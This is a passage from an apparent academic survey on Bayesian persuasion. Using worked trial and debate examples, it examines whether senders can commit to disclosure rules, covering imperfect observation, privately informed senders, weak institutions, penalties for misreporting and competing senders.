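Suppose the clerk is wrong one time in a hundred. If the judge is certain that the prosecutor will choose the careful test, she will treat any report of a sham test as the clerk's mistake and convict after every "guilty" result. But then the prosecutor can switch to the sham test and get everyone convicted, so the judge's certainty was misplaced. In the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, the judge expects the sham test and always acquits, which reduces the prosecutor's chance of a conviction from 0.5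 to 0.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that there is also an equilibrium in which the players randomise, and that its outcome is close to the outcome without errors. In the example, the prosecutor uses the sham test about once in 400 trials, so when the clerk reports a sham test, the judge can no longer dismiss the report as a mistake. After a "guilty" result she now considers guilt and innocence equally likely, and she convicts with probability 0.49. This makes the two tests equally good for the prosecutor, who gets a conviction with probability 0.497. Commitment keeps almost all of its value, but the equilibrium with no convictions still exists.

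Giovanni Maggi's 1999 reply relies on private information. If the leader's choice depends on something only he knows, the follower can't be sure of that choice beforehand, so she has a reason to trust what she sees. Suppose the prosecutor's office can't afford the careful test in one trial out of 50, and only the prosecutor knows which trials these are. The judge then takes a report of a sham test seriously and acquits. The prosecutor uses the careful test whenever he can afford it, and gets a conviction in those trials with probability 0.495. His private information is about his budget, not the defendant's guilt, so it is consistent with the assumption that he doesn't know the state.

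These replies make small errors less worrying, but they don't help an audience that sees none of a party's preparation. The judge in these examples hears from a clerk who is right 99 percent of the time.

The respondent also has to see the accuser's strategy before he prepares his own. If he sees it imperfectly, Bagwell's argument suggests that the outcome may be the same as if both had prepared at the same time. That matters little when one side's gain is always the other's loss, because the order of preparation then makes no difference. In other debates, it could bring back the many equilibria that preparing in sequence was meant to eliminate.

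### Where Kamenica and Gentzkow expect commitment to hold

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe five kinds of setting in which they consider the assumption a reasonable approximation:

| Setting | Example | What holds the sender to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires disclosure | A prosecutor in a US criminal trial | *Brady v. Maryland*, which requires him to disclose material evidence that favours the accused |
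| The sender knows the facts but follows a fixed disclosure rule | A school that gives coarse grades | The grading policy |
| An organisation has a procedure for gathering information | A university department's tenure reviews | Contracts or reputation |
| The public can see that a study is under way and check its results | A registered clinical trial | A change of design makes the study invalid |
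| The receiver watches the test | A soft drink maker's public taste test | The receiver sees both the design and the result |

Most of these examples have a single sender and a standing procedure. The prosecutor has an opponent, but the *Brady* duty applies to him, not the defence. Kamenica and Gentzkow also point out that if an unexpected witness comes forward with evidence that helps the accused, the prosecutor has to disclose it, even though it wasn't part of the investigation he designed. So the law stops him from hiding results without giving him control over what evidence turns up.

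They also defend the assumption for settings without commitment. No other form of communication gives a lone sender more, so their model at least sets an upper limit on what he can gain. This defence doesn't apply to a debate. An accuser can do better against a blurring respondent who argues live than against one who commits to a strategy, so her payoff under commitment is not an upper limit on what she could get without it.

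### The economists in the Harvard case

Li and Norman think the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions fits their model well. Students for Fair Admissions, which brought the case, claimed that Harvard intentionally discriminated against Asian American applicants. The two sides' economists reached vastly different conclusions from the same data because they used different statistical models. Li and Norman stress that both had the same information and designed their own analyses.

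The first premise is plausible here because this was a federal civil case, subject to disclosure rules. The shared data also support the fourth, since an economist who distorted his results would face a rival who could rerun the analysis. Another objection is that a sender in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model can reveal the state completely, which real investigations seldom do. They suggest defining the state as whatever the most informative available investigation would find. That works here because, with shared data, this state can be the same for both sides. It would be harder to define in a debate where each party had evidence that the other could not examine.

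The weak point is that the model has each party choose its experiment before anyone can know the result. An economist who already has the data can try many statistical models, see which ones favour his client, and then decide what to report. Nothing in Li and Norman's account suggests that either economist did this, but the disclosure rules would not have prevented it, and they protect drafts from disclosure. By contrast, major medical journals will consider a trial only if it was registered before it enrolled any subjects. The rival economist can partly substitute for registration by showing the court how the result changes under other models.

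### A televised political debate

The assumption fits a televised debate between candidates much less well, although political debates are one of Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's main examples. A candidate rehearses her lines, but nobody will disallow one she thinks of on stage. She usually calls no witnesses, so she can change her mind mid-sentence. She may care about her reputation, but an election gives her a strong reason to put the next few weeks first. Viewers haven't read her briefing notes, so they can't tell whether she avoided a subject on purpose or forgot it.

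Little considers commitment poorly suited to explaining campaigns, because he thinks politicians under campaign pressure are unlikely to be able to refrain from exaggerating if it would help them win. He finds the assumption more plausible for partisan media, where managers set lasting guidance on how to cover bad news rather than dictating every story.

A party could come closer to the commitment the model assumes by announcing before the debate that an independent institute will estimate the cost of its plans and publish the result. The party would then be committed on the cost of its plans, but not on anything else its candidate said.

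Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk hope that competition between social platforms will reduce toxic argument. They cite audio networks such as Clubhouse, where moderators can ban people who argue this way. But speakers there answer one another in real time, and moderation can stop one side from drowning out the other without making either side keep to a prepared strategy.

### The objection that commitment explains too little

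Little's main complaint is that a model that uses commitment as a stand-in can't show that commitment is what makes real persuasion work, not that the assumption is too strong. He accepts that full commitment can be a convenient stand-in for whatever makes people tell the truth when a lie would help them. He also accepts that the model's conclusions are at least partly robust to a small chance that the sender breaks his promise, because a sender who will sometimes lie more than he promised can promise to lie a little less.

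Little then asks what general insight these models have produced, and considers three candidates. The first is that people can gain by binding themselves, but game theorists already knew this from the prisoner's dilemma and models of bargaining. The second is that commitment is worth more to a sender whose payoff is convex in the audience's beliefs, but he finds this hard to apply to real politics. The third is that a speaker who makes favourable claims more often makes each one less persuasive. He considers this important, but models without commitment show it too.

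He also compares the theory's popularity with its use in empirical research. Google Scholar had almost no hits for "Bayesian persuasion" in 2012, but by 2021 it had nearly as many as for "costly signaling", an older theory in which a message is credible because the sender has to give something up to send it. He looked through the results informally and found that the work on Bayesian persuasion was almost entirely theoretical, while many of the papers on costly signaling were empirical. He says this is only suggestive. New theories often take time to reach empirical researchers, though he thinks a decade is a long time to wait.

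Little's review largely leaves aside models with several senders, and his list does not include Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's comparison of adding and blurring. That comparison is a better candidate than the three he rejects because it yields a testable prediction. Unless both parties are indifferent between the two outcomes, audiences should never learn more from a debate in which the second party can only blur than from one in which it can only add. A fair test would need a respondent who committed to a way of blurring before knowing what the accuser would reveal. Hecklers and insulting candidates seldom do that, so evidence from ordinary toxic debates would do little to support or undermine the model.

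## Parties who already know something when they prepare

The debate model binds the parties to their plans and also assumes that, when they prepare, they know no more about the state than the citizens do. But accusers have often seen or heard something before they prepare. If an accuser has already looked through the minister's bank statements, what she found will influence which auditor she hires, so citizens can learn something from her choice before the auditor reports.

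### What the choice of a test gives away

In the original trial, a prosecutor who knows that the defendant is guilty has no reason to choose a different test, because the 3/7 rule already guarantees him a conviction. *Informed Information Design* (Koessler and Skreta, 2022) changes this by adding a third verdict. The judge acquits if the probability of guilt is below 1/3, imposes two decades in prison if it is at least 1/3 but below 2/3, and imposes three if it is at least 2/3. The prosecutor's payoff is the number of decades.

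Suppose the prior is again 0.3 and the judge infers nothing from the prosecutor's choice of test. The table shows the prosecutor's expected payoffs from three tests, each of which incriminates every guilty defendant.

| Innocent defendants incriminated | Posterior after "guilty" | If he knows of guilt | If he knows of innocence | If he knows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 7 | 1/3 | 2 | 1.71 | 1.80 |
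| 3 in 14 | 2/3 | 3 | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| None | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.90 |

An uninformed prosecutor chooses the test in the top row. A prosecutor who knows the defendant is guilty would gain by choosing the fully revealing test, which gets him three decades instead of two. But if prosecutors with guilty defendants always did this, only those with innocent defendants would still use the 6-in-7 test. The judge would then acquit whenever she saw that test, whatever its result.

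Accusers in Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's debate face the same temptation, because they benefit from every extra supporter. An accuser with a strong case wants citizens to know how strong it is.

### Why the solution concept has to change

Subgame-perfect equilibrium was enough when nobody had private information. But if the prosecutor knows the state and the judge doesn't, no self-contained part of the game begins when the judge sees his test, so subgame perfection can't require her to respond sensibly to a test she didn't expect.

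The usual replacement is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies what the judge believes after every test and requires her to act optimally on that belief. She now revises her belief twice. Seeing the test takes her from the prior to an interim belief β that the defendant is guilty, and seeing the result m takes her from β to a posterior:

P(guilty | test, m) = β × P(m | guilty) / [β × P(m | guilty) + (1 − β) × P(m | innocent)]

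If she expected the test, Bayes' rule determines β. For example, if every prosecutor chooses the same test, β equals the prior. But if she expected nobody to choose it, Bayes' rule doesn't apply, and a value for β has to be specified as part of the equilibrium.

In *Informed communication equilibrium*, Koessler and Skreta (2026) draw the same distinction for someone who designs a system of communication for other players. If the designer chooses the system before learning anything, perfect Bayesian equilibrium reduces to subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the designer is already informed, the equilibrium must also specify what the other players believe after an unexpected choice. One way to justify such a belief is to suppose that each type of designer occasionally makes that choice by mistake. If designers with bad news make the mistake far more often than those with good news, the other players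 should suspect bad news. Sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept, requires every belief to be the limit of beliefs justified by such mistakes.

### The pooling defence

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk reply that their results can still hold when parties have private information. In a *pooling equilibrium*, a party prepares the same strategy whatever it knows. Citizens therefore learn nothing from its choice and interpret the messages as they would if the party had been uninformed, so the outcome is the same as in the original model.

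To keep parties from deviating, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk assume that citizens respond to an unexpected strategy by believing whatever is worst for the party that chose it. Citizens conclude that the state is as low as possible if the accuser deviates, and as high as possible if the respondent does. In the three-verdict trial, the judge would take any test other than the 6-in-7 test as a sign that the prosecutor knew the defendant was innocent. With β = 0, the formula gives a posterior of 0, and the judge acquits.

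This argument fails if the test is perfectly accurate and so never incriminates an innocent defendant, because P("guilty" | innocent) is then zero. After a "guilty" result, the formula becomes 0/0 if β = 0, but it gives 1 for any positive β, however small, so sequential equilibrium requires the judge to accept the proof and impose three decades. A prosecutor who knows the defendant is guilty would therefore deviate. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk avoid this by assuming that tests can come as close to perfect accuracy as the parties like but never reach it. If the test incriminates even one innocent defendant in a thousand, a judge who starts out certain of innocence can attribute any "guilty" result to error.

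They take the construction from Zapechelnyuk's sole-authored 2023 article and say that it extends easily to their debate. The article compares an informed and an uninformed sender, each facing one receiver. It assumes that the sender always prefers the receiver to think better of his case, and that no test result is conclusive. Under these assumptions, both senders can bring about the same Pareto-undominated outcomes.

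The sender's preferences matter because a single audience belief has to deter him from switching tests, whatever he knows. Koessler and Skreta give an example in which no belief does. A sender wants the audience to choose A in state 1, where A is worth 3 to him, and B in state 0, where B is worth 1. Any other outcome is worth 0. The audience prefers B in state 1 and A in state 0, and gives state 1 a prior probability of 3/4. The best test for an uninformed sender gives him 1 on average in state 1 and 0 in state 0. If an informed sender runs an empty test instead, he gains in state 1 when the audience chooses A with a probability above 1/3, and in state 0 when that probability is below 1. At least one of these conditions must hold, so the original test is not an equilibrium choice. The accuser and respondent avoid this problem because each wants to move the estimate in one direction, whatever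 he knows.

The harsh beliefs support too many outcomes, which is a more serious difficulty for the debate model. In Koessler and Skreta's trial, every outcome that is feasible when the judge responds optimally can be an equilibrium under these beliefs, including one in which the prosecutor learns and proves nothing and the judge always acquits. A debate between two informed parties has the same problem. Suppose the accuser reveals the state almost exactly in a toxic debate, and citizens would take any attempt to drown her out as a sign that the state was 1. The respondent would then not interfere with her report, and citizens would learn almost everything, whereas Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's theorem predicts that they learn nothing when the parties are directly opposed. The pooling defence shows that the original outcome can still occur, but gives no reason to expect it over the others.

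### Whether the harsh beliefs are plausible

Suppose everyone expects the 6-in-7 test, but the prosecutor instead chooses one that is wrong only once in a thousand times, for guilty and innocent defendants alike, and the result is "guilty". To deter this deviation, the judge has to keep her posterior below 2/3. The result multiplies the odds of guilt by 999, so her interim belief β must have been below about 1 in 500. She must have been almost certain that a prosecutor who asked for a nearly perfect test knew the defendant was innocent.

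That belief is odd, because if the judge inferred nothing from the choice of test, a prosecutor who knew the defendant was innocent would expect 0.003 from this test instead of 1.71, while one who knew the defendant was guilty would expect almost 3 instead of 2.

Game theorists use *refinements* to exclude equilibria that rest on implausible beliefs. A common one, the *intuitive criterion*, forbids the audience from attributing a deviation to a type of player who could not gain from it under any belief. It is too weak to help here. If the judge were certain that the prosecutor knew of guilt, she would disregard even an "innocent" result, so a prosecutor with an innocent defendant would also gain from deviating. The criterion therefore allows her to attribute the deviation to him.

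Perez-Richet's *Interim Bayesian Persuasion* (2014) studies a setting with two verdicts, in which the sender knows whether his case is good and the receiver wants to approve only good cases. If a fully revealing test is available, a sender with a good case must win for certain in every equilibrium, because otherwise he would choose that test. In the original trial, the equilibrium outcomes are therefore all those in which the judge convicts all the guilty and up to three in seven of the innocent. These range from full disclosure to the prosecutor's best outcome as an uninformed sender. But if no test can prove that a case is good, any outcome consistent with the receiver's prior can be an equilibrium, because the receiver can attribute every deviation to senders with bad cases. Perez-Richet finds this lack of predictive power unsatisfying and some of the equilibria unreasonable. Mylovanov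 and Zapechelnyuk's debate is also a setting where no test can prove that a case is good, because of their accuracy condition.

He then applies three stronger refinements, all of which select the outcomes that are best for the sender with a good case. One of them treats an unexpected test as an attempt to switch to another equilibrium in which that test would be normal. The selected outcomes can differ from what an uninformed sender would choose. Suppose a test gives a noisy reading that tends to be higher for the guilty, and the prosecutor chooses only how much noise to allow. If the judge would acquit without further evidence, an uninformed prosecutor prefers some noise because it gets some innocent defendants convicted. But noise also lets some guilty defendants go free, so a prosecutor who knows the defendant is guilty chooses the noiseless test, and full disclosure is the only equilibrium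 outcome.

Koessler and Skreta propose a condition called *interim optimality*. An outcome fails it if there is another test, and a belief about who would choose that test, under which everyone included in the belief would strictly gain by switching to it. Outcomes that pass always exist, and all of them are perfect Bayesian equilibria. In the three-verdict trial, the 6-in-7 test fails because a prosecutor who knows the defendant is guilty would gain from the fully revealing test if the judge believed that only a prosecutor with that knowledge would choose it. Among the outcomes that pass, the 3-in-14 test gives the prosecutor the highest average payoff. His expected payoff before he learns the facts is then 1.35 instead of 1.80, so his private knowledge lowers it by a quarter.

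With only two verdicts, the 3/7 rule passes, and Koessler and Skreta show that the uninformed sender's best outcome also passes in a large class of other settings with two actions. But when a lone sender's payoff rises with the audience's estimate, as it does for an accuser who values every supporter, an outcome passes only if it gives him at least as much in every state as full disclosure would. Such an accuser therefore has to reveal everything if he argues alone and knows the exact state, by the same unravelling as with evidence.

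Most accusers know less than that. In *Bayesian signaling*, Hedlund (2014) considers a sender who has only a hint about which of two states is true, and whose payoff rises continuously with the receiver's belief. In a hypothetical example, an accusation is equally likely to be true or false, and a tip moves the accuser's estimate that it is true to 0.6 or 0.4, with equal chances. Her share of support equals the citizens' estimate that the accusation is true, and her payoff is the square root of that share. Without the tip, she would prefer to reveal nothing.

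Suppose she is expected to stay silent whatever the tip says. She could instead order an inquiry that exposes a false accusation one time in four and otherwise finds nothing. If citizens took this as a sign of a good tip, finding nothing would raise their estimate from 0.6 to 2/3. Her expected payoffs would be:

| Her tip | Silence | The inquiry, if citizens infer a good tip |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.707 | 0.735 |
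| Bad | 0.707 | 0.694 |

An accuser with a bad tip would lose by ordering the inquiry even if citizens held the belief most favorable to the accuser. Under the intuitive criterion, citizens should therefore attribute an inquiry to an accuser with a good tip. That accuser then gains by ordering one, so the criterion rules out an equilibrium in which both types stay silent.

Hedlund proves that this happens generally in his model. In every equilibrium that satisfies the criterion, either the sender's choice of test reveals his hint or the test reveals the state. This holds even where an uninformed sender would have revealed nothing. A sender with a good hint usually has to choose a different test from the one he would choose if the receiver already knew his hint, because otherwise a sender with a bad hint would copy him. The published version, *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender*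 (Hedlund 2017), reaches the same two possibilities with a different refinement. *Signaling through Bayesian persuasion* (Hedlund 2024) extends the analysis to more than two states. It studies senders who, like the accuser with the tip, would lose by full disclosure whatever prior they shared with the receiver.

The models in these papers have only one sender, so they don't show what happens when a respondent can add to the accuser's information or make it less clear. They suggest that the pooling defence is safest when the predicted outcome is full disclosure and weakest when the predicted outcome is silence.

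### The analogy with trade

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's other argument does use the conflict between the parties, and draws on the no-trade theorem that Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published in 1982. In the theorem, traders have already made every exchange that benefits them all. If one of them then learns something privately and offers a new deal, the others should realise that he would offer it only if it was good for him, and therefore bad for them, so they refuse.

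In the debate, the counterpart of refusing to trade is full disclosure when the parties argue constructively and no disclosure when they argue toxically. Either party can impose this outcome alone, and when their interests conflict, at least one of them always wants to. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk conjecture that the accuser does best to choose the same strategy whatever she knows, because any information her choice reveals can only help the respondent and so can only hurt her.

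The earlier example, in which the accuser needs 60 percent support, confirms them for constructive debates between directly opposed parties. If conclusive tests exist, she still wins with probability 0.4 whatever either party knows in advance, because each party can reveal the states that favour it.

The toxic version of the same debate is a counterexample. An uninformed accuser never wins it, because the respondent drowns out everything she reveals. Suppose instead that the accuser knows the state and the respondent doesn't. If the state is at least 0.6, she hires an auditor who always reports it exactly; otherwise she hires nobody. Citizens know both sides' strategies, so they can infer from the hiring alone that the state is at least 0.6. The respondent can drown out the auditor's report, but citizens will still know that she hired the auditor, so she wins either way. He therefore has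 no reason to interfere and lets the report through.

An accuser with a lower state can't gain by copying her, because the report would expose the lower state. The accuser therefore wins with probability 0.4 instead of 0. The respondent is indifferent about letting the report through, but he would strictly prefer to let it through if a few accusers with low states hired the auditor by mistake.

The analogy with trading fails because the respondent can't stop citizens from drawing conclusions about the accuser from their willingness to be audited, whereas a trader can refuse a deal. When the parties have private information, the toxic debate can be as informative about who should win as the constructive one.

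This equilibrium requires an infallible auditor. If every report could occur in every state, accusers with low states would hire him too, since they would otherwise certainly lose. Hiring him would then reveal nothing, and the respondent would go back to drowning him out. But the pooling defence, which requires such fallible tests, creates a problem for constructive debates. If citizens believe the worst of anyone who orders an unexpected test, even a nearly perfect one, neither party can impose full disclosure. Both may then stay silent, in which case even an accuser with a strong case loses.

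## When commitment is imperfect: theory and laboratory evidence

A party that knows nothing when it prepares its strategy may still be able to depart from it later. Its expert may give way under pressure, or the party may falsify a report and accept the penalty. Economists have modelled partial commitment in several ways, and the size of the prosecutor's loss depends on how his commitment fails.

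### A rule that binds only some of the time

In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) study a sender who publicly commissions a report from an institution that may not be independent. With some probability, the institution produces the report as announced. Otherwise, the sender learns the state and chooses the report's contents. The receiver sees the report but doesn't know whether the sender interfered.

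Suppose the prosecutor's announced rule binds him with probability c. The rule labels every guilty defendant "guilty", along with a share x of the innocent ones. When the rule doesn't bind, he calls everyone guilty, because only that label can lead to a conviction. The probability that a defendant is innocent but gets the label "guilty" is then:

0.7 × [cx + (1 − c)]

The judge convicts after "guilty" only if this is no more than 0.3, the probability that the defendant is guilty. This requires:

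cx + (1 − c) ≤ 3/7, or x ≤ 1 − 4/(7c)

With full commitment, x can be 3/7, as before. If c is 0.8, the prosecutor has to make up for his tampering by announcing a more accurate rule, with x lowered to 2/7. Out of 70 innocent defendants, the rule then covers 56 and labels 16 of them "guilty", and his tampering gets the other 14 labeled "guilty" too. In total, 30 innocent defendants are still labeled "guilty", so the judge still convicts 60 defendants in 100.

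He can do this until x reaches 0, which happens when c is 4/7. Below 4/7, the announced rule has no errors left to remove, and tampering alone gives the label to more than 30 innocent defendants, so the judge acquits everyone. Inventing another label wouldn't help, because whenever he was able to tamper he would use the label most likely to get a conviction. His chance of a conviction stays at 0.6 for every c down to 4/7, and then drops to 0.

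Little accepts that the conclusions of persuasion models partly survive a small chance that the sender breaks his promise. This example seems to support him strongly, since the prosecutor can be free to say what he likes 43 percent of the time and lose nothing. But it is a favourable case, because the judge needs only even odds to convict. If the prior probability of guilt is p and she convicts at a probability of q or more, the condition is:

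c ≥ 1 − [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − q) / q]

With a prior of 0.3, this gives:

| Probability of guilt needed to convict | Chance of conviction under full commitment | Lowest c that preserves it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.996 |

If the judge has to be 90 percent sure before convicting, a 5 percent chance of tampering is enough to prevent the prosecutor from winning any convictions. If she has to be certain, any chance of tampering is enough.

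Lipnowski and colleagues show that this last case is exceptional. With finitely many states and actions, a slight departure from full commitment lowers the sender's payoff only slightly, provided that the receiver can be persuaded to take the sender's favourite action while still considering every state possible. Almost all preferences meet this condition. However, whenever commitment has any value, there is some prior and some level of credibility at which a slight further drop in credibility makes the sender's payoff fall abruptly. That level is rarely full commitment, but the table shows that it can be very close.

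These figures assume that the prosecutor and the judge settle on the equilibrium the prosecutor likes best. If c is 0.7 or lower, there is another equilibrium in which the judge always acquits. A free prosecutor then gains nothing from any label, so he may as well call innocent defendants "guilty" and guilty ones "innocent", which gives the judge good reason to disregard the label. If c is above 0.7, the prosecutor can rule this equilibrium out by announcing a sufficiently accurate rule, and can guarantee a conviction probability just under 0.3 + 0.3c, which is 0.57 when c is 0.9. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski and colleagues prove a general result for senders whose payoff doesn't depend on the state. If the sender's payoff under full commitment is the same in every equilibrium, even his worst equilibrium payoff approaches it as c approaches 1.

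Weaker commitment can also help the audience. In the main example of *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, 1 if it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and nothing if it is below 1/4. The leader commissions a report from the central bank.

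| Probability that the bank is independent | Leader's best report | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves the firm at 1/4 or 3/4 | 3/2 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | Reveals the state | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Below 2/3 | Reveals nothing | 1 | 1/4 |

When the bank is independent two-thirds of the time, the leader has to commission a fully revealing report to keep good news believable. The firm then sometimes learns for certain that the economy is bad, and avoids a loss. The judge in the trial gets no such benefit, because she is indifferent whenever she convicts, for any value of c.

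An accuser who values every supporter loses some of her expected payoff as soon as her commitment weakens, but a small weakening reduces it only slightly. Suppose an accusation is equally likely to be true or false, her share of support equals the citizens' estimate that it is true, and her payoff is the square of that share. Under full commitment, she reveals the truth and her expected payoff is 1/2. If her rule binds with probability c, she makes the accusation whenever it is true or her rule does not bind. Citizens who hear the accusation then put its probability of being true at 1/(2 − c), and her expected payoff is 1/(4 − 2c). This is 0.45 when c is 0.9, 0.33 when c is 0.5, and 0.25 when c is 0.

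Min's *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (2021) allows the sender's preferences to depend on the state. According to Lipnowski and colleagues' summary of his results, a higher chance of commitment never hurts the sender. In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, which resembles the case of the adviser and the minister's budget, some chance of commitment makes both sides strictly better off than no chance.

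### Paying to misreport

A second way to weaken commitment is to let the sender misreport but penalize him for it. Suppose the prosecutor sees only the result of his test and incurs a penalty of k if he falsifies it, where a conviction is worth 1. If k is at least 1, he never gains by falsifying, and his expected payoff is 0.6, as before.

If the penalty k is below 1, the judge cannot always convict after "guilty", because the prosecutor would then falsify every "innocent" result. But under the 3/7 rule she is indifferent between the verdicts when she hears "guilty", so she can convict with probability k. The prosecutor's expected gain from falsifying a result then equals the penalty, so he is willing to report honestly. His chance of a conviction is 0.6k, so it declines steadily as the penalty shrinks, with no threshold at which persuasion suddenly fails. A penalty worth half a conviction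 preserves half of the value of commitment.

Yingni Guo and Eran Shmaya (2021) reach a related conclusion for a platform that issues probability forecasts and is penalized when they don't match the true frequencies. If the penalty is large enough, the platform can get its full-commitment payoff in equilibrium. Nguyen and Tan (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Messages*, find conditions under which a sender fully reveals his experiment's result. His lack of commitment can then be measured as the communication cost of sustaining the beliefs he wants to produce.

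What the sender is penalized for also matters. Eilat and Neeman (2023) let the penalty depend on what the receiver believes, reasoning that a receiver who doesn't believe the sender cannot be deceived. They call a strategy credible if it doesn't lead the sender to deceive the receiver.

The two kinds of penalty have different effects when the judge ignores the prosecutor. If he is penalized for falsifying a laboratory record, he has no reason to falsify one for a judge who isn't listening, so his reports are honest and she would do better to listen. If he is penalized only for deceiving her, he can tell a judge who ignores him anything without penalty. His reports may then be uninformative, which gives her reason to keep ignoring him. Laws against forging evidence penalize falsification itself, while a debater's discomfort at misleading people who trust him is closer to a penalty for deception.

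### What the audience can check

An audience often can't see how a sender assigns messages to cases, but can see how often he sends each message. For example, universities publish the distribution of their grades. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) call a rule for assigning messages credible if the sender can't gain by changing which cases get which message while keeping the frequency of each message the same.

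They compare a used-car seller with a school. In both examples, 30 percent of the cars or students are good, and the buyer or employer wants one only if it is good with probability at least 0.5. With full commitment, the seller and the school would both use the prosecutor's rule, passing all the good cases and three in seven of the bad ones. Suppose each of them instead secretly passes 60 of the 70 bad cases and fails everything else. The audience still sees 60 passes and 40 fails, and if it trusts the labels, the sender's total payoffs for 100 cases are:

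| Sender | Payoff from each case | If the sender keeps to the rule | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car seller | 2 for any sale, 1 for keeping a good car | 120 | 150 |
| School | 2 for placing a good student, 1 for a weak one | 90 | 60 |
| Prosecutor | 1 for any conviction | 60 | 60 |

The seller gains from the swap because he would rather keep the good cars. Buyers foresee this, so no label can persuade them and no cars are sold. The school would lose by placing weak students instead of good ones, so its rule is credible even though nobody can inspect its marking.

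The prosecutor gains nothing from the swap, so his rule is credible too. Lin and Liu show that the same is true of any rule used by a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state, such as an accuser who cares only about how many citizens support her. But such a sender also loses nothing by swapping. If guilty defendants paid the prosecutor even a small bribe for an acquittal, he would make the swap, and the judge would convict only innocent people. The result is therefore reassuring only if the sender has no private reason to care which cases get which label.

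It also requires a record of many cases. A school grades hundreds of students, but an accuser may hold only one debate on a subject, and citizens cannot check frequencies from a single message.

Counting messages doesn't help if the sender can run extra tests in private and hide the failures. Dai and colleagues cite the drug company Merck. After regulators approved its painkiller Vioxx, further trials tied it to heart problems, and Merck was slow to publish the results. Their numerical example has nearly the same payoffs as the trial in which the judge can impose two or three decades in prison. In that trial, a "guilty" result from the 6-in-7 test gets the prosecutor only two decades. A second, private test might get him a third decade, so he has a reason to keep testing, unlike the prosecutor in the original trial. An intermediate verdict therefore makes commitment more necessary.

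### Adding an opponent

A small loss of commitment can matter immediately when there is an opponent. In the trial with a defence attorney who can add information, the prosecutor reveals everything and gets a conviction with probability 0.3. Suppose his announced rule still reveals everything but binds him only with probability 0.9, while the attorney's script always binds.

Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor now labels 37 "guilty", including all 30 guilty ones and 7 of the 70 innocent ones. If the attorney added nothing, the judge would convict all 37. Instead, the attorney commissions a test that proves the guilt of 23 of them and produces no result for the rest. Of the remaining 14, 7 are guilty and 7 are innocent, so the judge, who breaks ties in the attorney's favour as before, acquits them all. The prosecutor gets 23 convictions instead of 30.

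In general, the opposed prosecutor gets a conviction with probability 0.7c − 0.4 as long as c is at least 4/7. A lone prosecutor loses nothing until c falls below 4/7, but any drop in c hurts the opposed one, because each innocent defendant he mislabels lets the attorney hide a guilty one. Announcing a less accurate rule would not help, since it would mislabel more innocent defendants and let the attorney hide more guilty ones.

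The judge now reaches the right verdict in 93 cases out of 100, compared with 100 under full commitment and 70 with a lone prosecutor. The prediction that constructive debate reveals the truth therefore holds approximately when the accuser's commitment is slightly imperfect.

The toxic case can be tested in the debate where the accuser needs 60 percent support and states and types are evenly spread. Suppose the respondent's script is to drown out everything, but it binds him only with probability c. When he is free, he hears the accuser's proof of the exact state first and drowns it out only if it would leave citizens with a higher estimate than an uproar would. Let e be the citizens' estimate after an uproar. The states behind the uproars must average e, which requires:

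c × (1/2 − e) + (1 − c) × (1 − e)²/2 = 0, so e = 1 / (1 + √c)

This value is 1/2 under full commitment and 0.53 when c is 0.8. It reaches 0.6 only when c falls to 4/9. If the accuser needs more than this value to win, she never wins, because any proof that a free respondent lets through points to an even lower state than an uproar does. Preparing vaguer evidence would not help her, because exact proof lets a free respondent hide the strongest cases, which makes an uproar look as suspicious as possible.

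The accuser's defeat is therefore quite robust in this example, but the prediction that citizens learn nothing is less so. When c is 0.8, citizens learn the exact state about one time in nine.

In both examples, one party is either fully committed or passive. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) treats two rival senders symmetrically, but neither commits to a strategy in advance. Both senders know the state, and the penalty for misreporting grows with the report's distance from the truth.

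In his introductory example, the state can be any number, and a decision maker wants to choose option A if it is at least 0 and option B otherwise. Sender 1 always wants A, sender 2 always wants B, and each gains 1 if the decision maker chooses their preferred option. A sender who misreports the state loses the distance between the report and the true state. When one report favors A and the other favors B, the decision maker follows the more extreme one.

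If the state is above 1/2, sender 2 tells the truth. To win, he would have to report a number below −1/2, which would cost more than 1. Sender 1 then has no need to exaggerate. If the state is below −1/2, the roles are reversed.

In closer cases, each sender has to be unpredictable. If sender 1 always told the truth when the state was 1/4, sender 2 could win with a report just below −1/4, which would take just over 1/2 off his payoff. If sender 1 always exaggerated enough to prevent this, sender 2 would tell the truth, and sender 1 would then do better not to exaggerate. In equilibrium, each tells the truth half the time. Otherwise, sender 1 picks a number at random between 1/4 and 3/4, and sender 2 picks one between −3/4 and −1/4. When sender 2 lies, he always beats a truthful opponent and beats an exaggerating one half the time, so the decision maker wrongly chooses B with probability 1/4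 + 1/8, or 3/8.

If the cost of lying doubles, both senders tell the truth whenever the state is more than 1/4 away from 0, instead of 1/2, so raising the cost moves the outcome towards full revelation. Vaccari shows that the decision maker always learns something if lying has any cost, however small, because a sender she ignored would avoid that cost by telling the truth.

Vaccari's model also has equilibria in which the decision maker always chooses correctly, but they depend on odd beliefs. In one of them, sender 1 has to exaggerate to a fixed level whenever the state is slightly positive. If he tells the truth and both senders report 1/4, the decision maker chooses B, even though sender 2 would have no reason to invent a report that favours A. Vaccari shows that the partially revealing equilibrium survives a small chance that the decision maker misreads a report, while none of these equilibria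 do.

This is better evidence about live debates with a penalty for lying than about scripts that are not always binding, because Vaccari's senders know the facts when they choose what to say, while Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's parties prepare without knowing them.

### Whether people use and understand commitment

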